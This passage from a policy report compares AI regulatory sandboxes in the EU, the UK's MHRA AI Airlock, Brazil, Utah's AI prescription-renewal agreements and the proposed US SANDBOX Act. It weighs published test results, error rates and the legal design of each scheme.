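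Firms may also apply in the hope of attracting investment. Ahern cites research that found more venture investment in fintech where regulators had introduced sandboxes. That research concerns financial firms, often in sandboxes that could relax rules, so the finding may not apply to sandboxes that mainly offer advice.

### A procedure for technical tests

Buscemi and colleagues address a more practical gap. The Act specifies what an authority must provide but not how it should test a system, and the available testing tools are scattered and inconsistent. They divide the sandbox process into 29 activities, from guidance before a firm applies to monitoring after it exits. From these they derive 15 requirements for the testing infrastructure, which they link to the developer's duties under the Act for high-risk systems.

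Their most useful distinction is between a "core" and an "extended" sandbox. In the core version, a regulator can work alone to settle legal questions, such as whether a product is high-risk and which assessment it needs. In the extended version, technical experts also test the system for accuracy, bias, robustness (how well it handles errors and unusual inputs) and security. These experts may be the regulator's own staff or outside hires.

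For Dedomena's credit score, the core version would establish which data and documents the law requires. Only the extended version would include testing the model on applicants whose repayment history is known, to check whether it wrongly rejects some groups more often than others. The core version would be valuable to the firm, but most of the safety learning would come from the extended version's tests. Spain's pilot included a compliance check, but the ministry has not described it in enough detail to show how much independent technical testing it involved.

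Buscemi and colleagues would keep technical testing optional. Because entry to the sandbox is voluntary, they would fit the format to each firm, and a firm that already has test results could submit those instead. This saves money and may attract more firms. But relying on a firm's own results repeats the weakness of Upstart's arrangement, in which the company produced all the figures. An authority could reduce the risk cheaply by rerunning a sample of the tests on data the firm has not seen.

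Authorities have some reason to choose the extended version, because the Act requires sandboxes to help develop tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The group is also planning open-source software, the Sandbox Configurator, for assembling tests to suit each product. If several countries used the same tests, they could combine results from similar systems, and firms would gain less by choosing one country's sandbox over another's. However, the procedure is based on a provisional reading of the Act, and it draws more on documents about sandboxes than on experience of running one.

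### The Council's recommendation on exemptions

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation with broader principles for sandboxes in every field, together with a European Innovation Act. The common rules for AI sandboxes were not yet in place. A recommendation does not bind member states, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

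The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced an agreed, non-binding text on 4 December. Under the text, a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, or flexibility in applying them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). This is closer to the fintech model than the AI Act is. But the text cannot suspend the Act, so it gives AI developers no new exemption from the high-risk requirements. A country could still relax one of its own laws, such as a licensing rule, for a developer's test.

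The Council also wants countries to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidential information, and to have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. Firms should have an exit strategy for bringing the product to market. For a firm like the trader lender, that strategy would have to cover what happens to the relaxed rule after the test.

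Governments should also make it easier to test in several countries at once, under agreements that divide responsibility between the authorities. AI authorities in the EU start with an advantage over the financial regulators in GFIN, because they apply the same Act and are due to get common entry rules from the Commission. Other laws that affect a test, such as hiring or health care laws, still differ between countries.

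The recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results and encourages governments and the Commission to agree on how to judge a sandbox. Common measures would make results easier to compare than they were in the fintech surveys. For AI, the most useful shared figures would show how often each kind of system harmed people. Firms may object that such figures are confidential, and the recommendation also calls for protecting confidential information. Authorities could publish combined totals for similar products instead, but only if they admit enough of them to hide any one firm's results.

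## The UK's AI Airlock and Brazil's data protection pilot

Spain's government announced that 11 AI systems had completed its pilot, but didn't say how often any of them failed. The UK's AI Airlock, which also doesn't relax rules for firms, has published error rates for several products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, launched the Airlock in spring 2024. It covers AI that British law treats as a medical device because it has a medical purpose, such as software that reads X-rays. The main rules for these devices date from 2002 and suit products that change little after sale. AI products change with every update, and those built on language models can give different answers to the same question.

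Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA's AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* described the Airlock as "not a route to market", and the MHRA stressed that selection is not approval. The MHRA's reports on the first two phases describe no waiver or exemption. The firms did not need one because nobody used the AI's output to treat patients. In the pilot's "real-world" tests, hospital staff used the AI on anonymised patient data, outside actual care. In the second phase, "real-world" tests used past or artificial data. The Airlock therefore only just counts as a regulatory sandbox, since some clinicians used the products, but not to treat patients.

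### A cohort built around the regulator's questions

The pilot took applications for two weeks in autumn 2024 and received about 40. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) lists four main criteria: the product could benefit patients, is new, raises a regulatory problem, and is ready to test. Firms also needed their own data and somewhere to run the tests. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five. One, Lenus Health, withdrew after becoming insolvent, which left four.

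The second phase attracted 51 applications for seven places. Across both phases, the MHRA admitted about 13 percent of applicants, the same share as Brazil's central bank. About three quarters of the applicants in each phase were firms with few employees.

The FCA asks whether a firm needs a sandbox. The MHRA instead picked a portfolio of products to "maximise the breadth of learning", so its choices depended more on what it wanted to learn. Three of the four pilot firms also wanted to explore whether their products counted as medical devices. The MHRA left that question out because time was short and other regulators were already studying it.

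Choosing firms that were ready to test made quick tests possible, but it probably also made the results look better than they would have across the whole market. Evaluators from the University of Nottingham found that the chosen firms already had well-developed ideas about the regulatory problems they were testing. A firm with no hospital partner or test data, whose product might carry more risk, had little chance of getting in.

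### Wrong answers and missing answers

AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which uses national clinical guidelines to answer doctors' questions. It finds relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to reduce "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false or have no basis in the source. Doctors asked either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o clinical questions without knowing which they were using.

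Reviewers checked 436 answers from each system. They found 23 hallucinations from ChatGPT-4o (5.3 percent) and none from SmartGuideline. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent.

An earlier version also produced no hallucinations, but it failed to answer 35 of 413 questions. Its strict safety rules made it handle unfamiliar wording poorly. AutoMedica cut the failures to five of 436, but the tool could still answer a question about signs that a leg ulcer needs referral and give no reply when asked for the "referral criteria". The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage retrieval and that developers check for other kinds of error whenever they adjust a model.

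The comparison with ChatGPT-4o shows that SmartGuideline was safer than one general chatbot, which newer models have since replaced. The team had no time to compare SmartGuideline with doctors looking up the guidelines themselves. That comparison would have been closer to Singapore's test of PolicyPal, and more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

### AI checking AI, and people checking AI

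Philips, the medical technology company, tested whether one language model could evaluate another's work. It generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports and had a language model score summaries of both real and artificial reports. Two radiologists then reviewed 70 of the scored summaries. They agreed with the judging model's accuracy scores 75 percent of the time and its completeness scores 65 percent of the time. The judging model gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the radiologists considered the advice inappropriate.

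This is a useful warning for regulators hoping to use AI to check many products cheaply. It shows less about Philips' own product, which writes the summary section of radiology reports, because the team did not assess whether the summaries were clinically correct.

OncoFlow, whose software prepares cancer cases for hospital meetings, surveyed 16 clinicians about how AI should explain its recommendations. Twelve said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and only one would accept a recommendation without any reasoning. The software had a hallucination rate of 3.4 percent, so clinicians would have errors to catch. But the survey measured what they wanted to see, and a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A better test would have given clinicians some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counted how many they caught.

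The fourth firm, Newton's Tree, tested a dashboard that monitors AI after release. It tracks changes in the AI's input data and output, and how often staff agree with the AI. At two hospitals, staff read chest X-rays with AI assistance. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly level in Leeds. Glasgow's four readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working normal hours.

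The MHRA interpreted the Glasgow result as over-reliance on the AI. That would be an important safety finding, because many developers count on a human check to catch their product's mistakes. But the result came from an interim analysis of 180 reports, and a single reader might have accounted for much of the trend. Agreement with the AI would also rise if the trainees were learning when it was right. The researchers would need to know how often readers accepted a wrong suggestion to tell these explanations apart.

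### Seven more products, three of them tested

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products and three regulatory problems: keeping a product within its stated purpose, managing updates and monitoring after release, and measuring the performance of AI used in laboratory diagnosis.

| Product | What it does | Main question | How the Airlock examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
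| TORTUS | Writes notes of medical consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Technical tests and workshop |
| Nu and Aegis | Support and monitor people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Workshop only |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How can its developer monitor and update it safely? | Technical tests and workshop |
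| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye disease | How can a firm monitor AI when patients are few? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can a firm detect worse results for some skin tones? | Workshop only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue images for bowel cancer | Which measures of performance are right? | Technical tests and workshop |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue images for cancer | How should a firm prove performance and manage retraining? | Workshop only |

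The findings on the four products that were examined only in workshops are mostly expert opinion. Regulators, clinicians and patient representatives could discuss how DeepX should look for missed cancers on darker skin, but they could not learn from a workshop how often the software missed them.

In tests of TORTUS without active safeguards, about 39 percent of its notes showed signs of going beyond note-taking, for example by offering something close to a diagnosis. With safeguards, the share fell to 20 percent. A firm could therefore honestly describe its product as a note-taker even though the product sometimes gives clinical advice.

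TORTUS also had two safeguards. One removed invented statements and worked both in laboratory tests and in ordinary use. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the software with hostile instructions. It made a large difference in laboratory tests but no significant difference in ordinary use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. A regulator that had seen only the laboratory results would have overestimated how much the second safeguard helped in ordinary use.

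### A plan for updates

The second phase also examined how a regulator can keep up with a model that keeps changing, the problem that ended Upstart's no-action letter. PANProfiler's developer compared two versions of its software. The newer one performed better and had the same purpose and risk category, but the firm could not tell from existing guidance whether the update needed a new assessment.

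One possible answer is a "predetermined change control plan", in which the developer lists the changes it expects to make, the evidence each will need and the results that would block it. An assessor can then approve the plan once instead of reviewing every update. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, wrote such a plan for Safe Summarisation. It covers changes to the tool's instructions, reference data and underlying language model. Whether an update can go ahead depends on the hallucination rate and the completeness of summaries, which staff already monitor.

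The plan has to cover more than the software. DeepX considered gradually reducing how often a clinician confirms its results. That could make the product riskier even if the model didn't change, because clinicians would catch fewer of its mistakes.

Draft regulations that would give these plans a legal basis appeared while the MHRA was writing up the Airlock's second phase. They apply only to products that an Approved Body, an organisation authorised to certify devices, has to assess, so general laboratory tests such as PANProfiler would not qualify. The MHRA and regulators abroad had already published principles for such plans, so the timing is weak evidence that the Airlock led to the draft. As with Malaysia's identity checks, the Airlock's tests may have improved the details of a reform that was already under way.

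### Many recommendations, no finished rule

The pilot produced 40 recommendations and the second phase 31, several of them for manufacturers or Approved Bodies. The MHRA says on its *AI Airlock* page that the reports are not formal guidance. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants were broadly satisfied. Their most consistent concern was that the work had not yet led to clearer guidance and policy.

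The MHRA passed the findings to an expert commission it had set up, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026). The commission's recommendations, published in September, include continuous monitoring of AI devices and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The commission also proposed staged authorisation for new AI models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the L-plates on a British learner driver's car. Like the FCA's restricted authorisation, this could bring products into use under tighter conditions, which the Airlock cannot do. The government was to respond separately.

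The Airlock will continue until 2029 with £1.2 million a year, according to Health Tech World's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme with a £3.6 million funding boost* (2026). If it keeps taking seven products a year, each will cost about £170,000. That is a lot for a programme that mainly produces advice, but not much if the advice improves the rules for every AI device. The third phase opened in October 2026, with a focus on monitoring after release and plans for longer tests. Participants in the second phase had about six months, while the Airlock's technical experts thought testing alone needed six to twelve.

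### Mental health, and a proposal to relax rules

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, opened a separate Airlock for mental health. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37 percent of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or general wellbeing. Whether such a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, so similar products can face very different rules. The new Airlock will explore what evidence and safeguards such products should have. The charity Wellcome is funding it until autumn 2028 as part of a wider programme, according to Medical Device Network.

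The second phase has already shown how hard it is to separate wellness products from medical devices. Workshop participants accepted the weight-loss product's general tips on diet and exercise as wellness advice. They changed their minds when it remembered a user's history and interpreted that person's test results, although each feature seemed low-risk on its own. A chatbot that starts with breathing exercises and later tracks a user's depression could likewise become a medical device without its developer intending it.

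The UK government's AI Growth Lab would go much further than either Airlock. In October 2025 ministers proposed supervised tests in which regulators could temporarily suspend or modify particular rules for AI products in fields such as healthcare, transport and professional services. This is close to the fintech model and would let regulators see what happens when AI does something the rules now prevent. It would also expose real people to products that do not meet every ordinary requirement, so its safeguards would matter more than the Airlock's. The Lab was still a proposal when the government's call for evidence closed in January 2026, and broad powers to suspend rules would need legislation.

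### Brazil's slow start

Brazil's data protection authority is preparing a narrower pilot on how firms can make AI systems that use personal data transparent to the people they affect. Brazilian law lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions about them, but that right is of little use to a rejected borrower who cannot find out which factors the system used.

Brazil's data protection authority can offer firms only limited relief. A 2021 law on start-ups lets Brazilian regulators suspend their own rules for firms in a sandbox, but the main duties on personal data come from a statute that only the legislature can change. The central bank had the same problem in its fintech sandbox and turned away projects that needed new legislation.

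The authority consulted the public on the idea in late 2023. By March 2026 it still hadn't finished its forms for firms, so it had no test results to report. So far, the pilot shows only how long a new regulator can take to set up a test.

Thiago Moraes, a researcher who also works at Brazil's data protection authority, told a United Nations internet forum in June 2025 that people affected by an AI system should have a meaningful role before, during and after a test, even if the system never processes their data (Digital Watch, *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*, 2025). The Airlock invited patient representatives to its workshops, but Woodnewton still recommended involving patients more. Patients might ask about harms that firms and regulators had not thought to measure.

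### What attracts firms without relief

The Airlock drew about 91 applications in two short rounds, while Mexico's sandbox, which can grant exemptions, drew nine in more than seven years. Firms evidently want more than regulatory relief. In the Nottingham interviews, participants said they hoped to understand the rules, influence future ones and gain legitimacy, and they also valued a higher public profile. One called the safety testing difficult and time-consuming but "something we need to do anyway".

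That last reason probably explains why these firms value advice so much. A company that wants to sell medical AI in Britain must eventually satisfy the device rules, and about two thirds of the second phase's applicants had products at the prototype or pre-clinical stage. Spain's applicants also faced a demanding law that nobody had much experience applying. Brazil's authority may find recruitment harder because data protection law already covers existing firms. A firm unsure whether it complies may hesitate to show its system to the agency that could fine it.

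The lack of relief may also make it easier to publish failures. Airlock results don't determine whether a firm gets or keeps a licence, so the firm has less reason to hide bad ones. It still has a reputation to protect, and the MHRA attached a disclaimer to the Philips case stating that the results implied no deficiency in the company's products.

But the approach works only if researchers can test a product without affecting anyone. A hospital takes a chest X-ray whether or not AI reads it, so researchers can compare the AI's answer with a doctor's while the patient gets the usual care. The trader lender cannot do this, because only real loans show who repays. The Airlock's method also cannot show whether patients recover faster or are harmed when doctors act on the AI's advice.

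The regulator also relied heavily on the firms' own work. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, its staff helped shape the questions and advised on methods, but the firms ran all the technical tests and analysed the results. In the pilot, the MHRA had no access to the test data and did not review the products' technical files. It considered this appropriate because it was exploring gaps in the rules, not certifying products. Its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the tests a snapshot of the firms' wider work. Still, hospitals should not treat the published error rates as independent results.

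As a partial remedy, the PANProfiler team proposed a national collection of tissue images for testing diagnostic AI. It would include difficult cases and images from different laboratories and patients of different backgrounds. If developers could not train on the images, an assessor could run competing products on the same cases and compare their mistakes. Workshop participants supported shared data of this kind but did not settle who would own it, keep it up to date or decide who could use it.

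## Utah's AI agreements and the proposed US SANDBOX Act

Utah already sets aside particular rules for an AI company during a supervised test, which British ministers have only proposed doing through their AI Growth Lab. The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and put it in charge of a sandbox. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would allow similar but much longer waivers of federal rules, and would give the regulators who wrote those rules a weaker role.

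### How a Utah agreement works

A company applies by identifying the state rule that hinders its product. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, it must then show that it has the technical skill to run the product, the money to meet its obligations, and a workable plan for monitoring risks. It must also show that the likely benefits to consumers outweigh those risks and that the test is small and short enough to suit them. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office tries to make a demonstration version of the product misbehave before signing an agreement.

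The agency that regulates the field has to sign too, so the office cannot overrule it. The agreement may waive a rule, adjust fines or give the company time to correct a breach. In return, the company agrees to limit the number of users, adopt safeguards, make disclosures to users and report regularly. A first test can last 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320*, passed in 2026, added an agreement that only clarifies how a law applies to an AI product, similar to the FCA's individual guidance.

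Seven companies are known to have signed agreements that provide relief.

| Company | Date | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | December 2024 | Talks with teenage students about their mental wellness |
| Dentacor | May 2025 | Helps diagnose certain dental conditions |
| Doctronic | October 2025 | Renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs |
| Legion Health | By October 2026 | Renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs |
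| August AI | By October 2026 | Renews prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | October 2026 | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it |
| Expect Fitness | October 2026 | Assesses patients and plans pelvic floor exercises |

All seven work in health, although the sandbox is open to any field that the state regulates. Three companies now renew prescriptions, so Utah can compare companies doing the same work, which Spain cannot do with its 12 assorted systems. The office also had about 40 new proposals to assess when it presented its *Healthcare AI* slides to Utah's Medical Licensing Board.

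### ElizaChat and the law on mental health chatbots

ElizaChat was developing an app that schools could offer to students (TechBuzz News, 2024). Its chats about friendships or stress could turn into therapy, which requires a licence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the agreement gave the company 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into therapy and required a procedure for passing severe cases to a trusted adult.

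This relief was narrow because it excused the app for drifting into therapy by accident but did not let it act as a therapist. The most useful result would have been the share of conversations in which the app drifted into therapy, like the figure the MHRA published for TORTUS's note-taking software. The office does not appear to have published any results for ElizaChat.

Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots, H.B. 452, in 2025. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they may do with personal information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), a chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement. The company may not choose or tailor advertisements based on what a person tells the chatbot.

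The law was probably based more on a study than on the sandbox test. Mental health was the office's first research subject, and at its launch it invited companies and academics to take part, as Government Technology reported. The office had not yet signed any agreements. ElizaChat signed in December 2024 and the law had been enacted by April 2025, which left at most four months for a test to produce results and for legislators to act on them. The office has not said which evidence the law drew on.

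The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five laws the office has supported. One created the office. Two, on deepfakes and on moving personal data between social networks, concern products that no agreement has tested. The fourth extends disclosure duties to more uses of AI, and the fifth is the chatbot law. So far the office seems to have influenced legislation through research and advice, which it could have provided without any power to waive rules.

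### What Doctronic was allowed to do

Doctronic's AI handles patients whose prescriptions have run out. It asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. State law reserves the decision to renew for licensed professionals.

The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription, or against the doctors whose names appear on those renewals. The contract also excuses the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and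 give patients access to them. This exemption is odd for a test that is supposed to reveal harm, because a patient's own doctor could use those records to spot a mistake.

The relief works like a no-action letter, but it covers conduct that would otherwise be illegal, whereas the FCA issued its letters for tests it already believed were compliant. Patients can still sue. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission, which is sensible because some Kenyan firms used their sandbox admission to raise money.

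Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore also depends on the FDA not intervening. The office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

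The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Its independence grows in three phases:

- In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards.
- In the third, doctors check a random sample.

The original contract let Doctronic apply for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The office later changed this to 250 within each group of drugs. Under the old terms, Doctronic could have renewed 250 prescriptions for blood-pressure pills and then applied for the second phase for antidepressants as well. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

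Every month Doctronic reports how many renewals its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It also sends a random sample of cases with personal details removed. It must also report harm to patients, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who has a stroke four months after a bad renewal may never think to tell the company.

### The first five months

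The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that, after about three months, neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. When doctors and the AI disagreed, the company's analysis rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office concluded that these weaknesses were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

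In May the state published figures for the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six. They considered about nine of the 28 referrals overly cautious.

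A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97 percent of the recommended cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. This method can only raise the score. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first had approved, but the published account mentions no second review of those. The office told the Medical Board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but it would need second opinions on a random sample of all cases to establish that.

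The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a kidney problem, the doctor might not have known that anything was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this weakness in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) and considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It later listed better use of those records among its changes to the pilot, along with outside validation of the company's data.

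Those changes are regulatory learning, although they affect one contract rather than a general rule. Utah also released more about this test in five months than India's central bank has released about any of its 21 successful products. But the figures do not show how the AI performs without a doctor, because a doctor had to approve every renewal. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

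Utah's agreements also set different standards for moving to the next stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, which doctors review before the prescription goes out. It then needs more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which doctors review after the prescription goes out. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement, and even its more generous figure of 97 percent, would fall short of Legion's first threshold. Legion handles fewer types of drug, so a higher standard may be easier to meet, but the state should explain the difference.

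### The Medical Board and the move to new prescriptions

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the Doctronic pilot. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is never purely administrative because somebody has to check doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip those checks can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

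The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answered the worry about immediate danger but did not explain why the state had left out the board, which advises it on licensing doctors. The board has since formed a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and outside evaluators will also vet new proposals.

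In the same letter, the state reassured the board that Doctronic's AI could not initiate prescriptions. Less than six months later, the state approved another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to do that. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Nolla's acne service would start at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described the service as one of three new pilots. All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

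Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law professor who also advises the office, had warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Nolla differs because it needed its own agreement and starts under stricter supervision. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI needs at least 95 percent agreement and must never miss a case it is required to stop, such as a pregnant patient. It can prescribe only creams and similar treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake should usually do less harm than one with heart medication.

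Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The office had said an extension would require a decision, but it does not appear to have announced a decision. It has told the Medical Board about several permanent arrangements it is considering, including AI working under a doctor's supervision and a kind of licence that an AI would earn through a monitored "digital residency". The refill tests do not yet appear to have led to any Utah law.

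### What the SANDBOX Act would allow

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 10 September 2025. The bill would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge of a federal AI sandbox. Its four stated purposes are to encourage AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, and do not include finding out which rules protect people.

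Any person or company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a US business or planned to set one up. A product would qualify if it used AI "in whole or in part", even if it was not new. A business or production method that used AI would also qualify. A factory that scheduled its shifts with AI could therefore ask to be excused from a workplace safety rule.

The company could request a waiver or modification of almost any federal agency's rules or guidance, including rules Congress had ordered the agency to write, but it could not get a waiver of a statute. It would have to name each rule, describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. Those benefits could be more efficient operations or new jobs, and would not have to include any benefit to consumers.

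OSTP would have 14 days to pass the application to the agencies concerned, and each agency would have 90 days to decide, extendable once by 30 days. If an agency did not answer in time, OSTP's director would presume it had no objection and could proceed. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver over the agency's objection.

The director could also propose a waiver without a company's request, and any company could apply to use it once it was granted. If an agency refused such a proposal, the director would respond in writing to the agency's concerns and then, it appears, decide whether that response was good enough.

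A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each, to a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. The company would not have to show that its product had proved safe or that there was more to learn from the test.

Companies would report any harm within 72 hours and submit fuller reports near the start, middle and end of each waiver. Every year OSTP would tell Congress how many applications it had received and approved, who had received waivers, which rules it had waived, how many consumers they affected, and what benefits and harms had followed.

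By early May each year, the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The director could add any other rule to the list "for any reason". Congress could then act through a fast-track joint resolution, with limits on committee delay in both chambers and a two-hour cap on House debate. In the Senate, a minority could not stop debate from starting, but the bill doesn't limit its length, so a filibuster could still block the resolution. The president would also have to sign it.

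This links tests to rules more directly than any other sandbox discussed here, and it would have helped firms like Kenya's securities depository, which passed its test and then waited for rules. The director would have to explain why each waived rule should be amended or repealed, and do the same for rules that agencies had refused to waive, but the bill does not require a similar list of rules that the tests showed to be necessary.

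The bill has not become law. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page *SANDBOX Act of 2025* shows no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Cruz or another member will have to reintroduce it.

### Silence as consent

Mexico's experience supports setting a deadline, as its authorities had granted no sandbox permits by March 2026. Without a deadline, an agency can block a product without giving a reason by ignoring the application indefinitely. Ninety days is also a realistic time for one application, slightly more than the FCA allows itself for a full assessment.

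The bill does not limit the number of applications. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors the executive branch, warns that companies could file thousands and win approval for whatever the agency had no time to read. Suppose an agency can assess 20 applications properly in 90 days and receives 100. It would have to refuse the other 80 in a hurry or let them through. The bill makes refusing harder by requiring the agency to explain, for each refusal, what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm is, and why approving part of the request would not work.

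The bill is slightly milder than this criticism implies. If the agency misses the deadline, the director may proceed but does not have to approve the waiver. The waiver also needs a written agreement with the company, which the agency normally signs, though it is unclear whether an agency that had not answered would have to sign. A better default would keep the rule in force after a missed deadline and require the agency to explain the delay publicly.

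Automatic renewal is harder to justify. Temporary relief for Canada's crypto platforms has continued for years, even though regulators must decide on each extension. Under the SANDBOX Act, the burden would fall on whoever wanted the relief to end.

### The sponsor's case and its critics

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill as a way to test and launch AI without outdated or inflexible federal rules getting in the way, with safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. The committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, quotes supporters including Dell Technologies and the Coalition for Health AI.

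The SANDBOX Act's safeguards have gaps. Consumers would keep their right to sue for actual damages, but that does not help them when only an agency can enforce the rule. The bill protects no equivalent right for workers. It defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which would not obviously cover a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty model. OSTP could revoke a waiver during its term only if the company broke its agreement. If a product turned out to be dangerous while the company was complying, the waiver would continue unless the agreement covered that situation.

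*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, argued in September 2026 that the bill "creates an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". "Broad" is accurate because many rules and businesses qualify. But the phrase "unfettered deregulation" in the full title goes too far, because statutes stay in force, agencies can refuse, and courts can review their decisions.

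Even the bill's critics may not all see its mechanism as unprecedented. Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, calls the bill a way to hand out political favours, but says it follows the Trump administration's existing practice of granting exemptions to individual firms. The bill does appear to be new in combining waivers across nearly all agencies with a White House office that can overrule those agencies and a fast route to repeal.

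The Writers Guild of America objects that applicants rather than regulators would drive the risk assessments. That is only partly right, because an agency must list the risks itself when it decides. But if the agency misses the deadline, the applicant's assessment may be the only one.

### Who has to prove what

| | Utah | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants relief | The AI office and the responsible agency, jointly | The agency, or OSTP's director on appeal |
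| If the agency does not answer | No agreement | The director presumes no objection |
| Number of users | The agreement must set a limit | No limit required |
| Longest relief | 3 years | 10 years |
| Renewal | The office decides | Automatic on request, with two exceptions |
| Early end | At any time, for any reason | Only if the company breaks its agreement |

In Utah, a company must persuade two government bodies before it starts and provide agreement rates before its AI gets more independence. Without this evidence, a doctor keeps approving every prescription. Under the SANDBOX Act, the company would also have to make a case at the start, but after that the agency would have to justify a refusal and the director would need a reason to deny a renewal.

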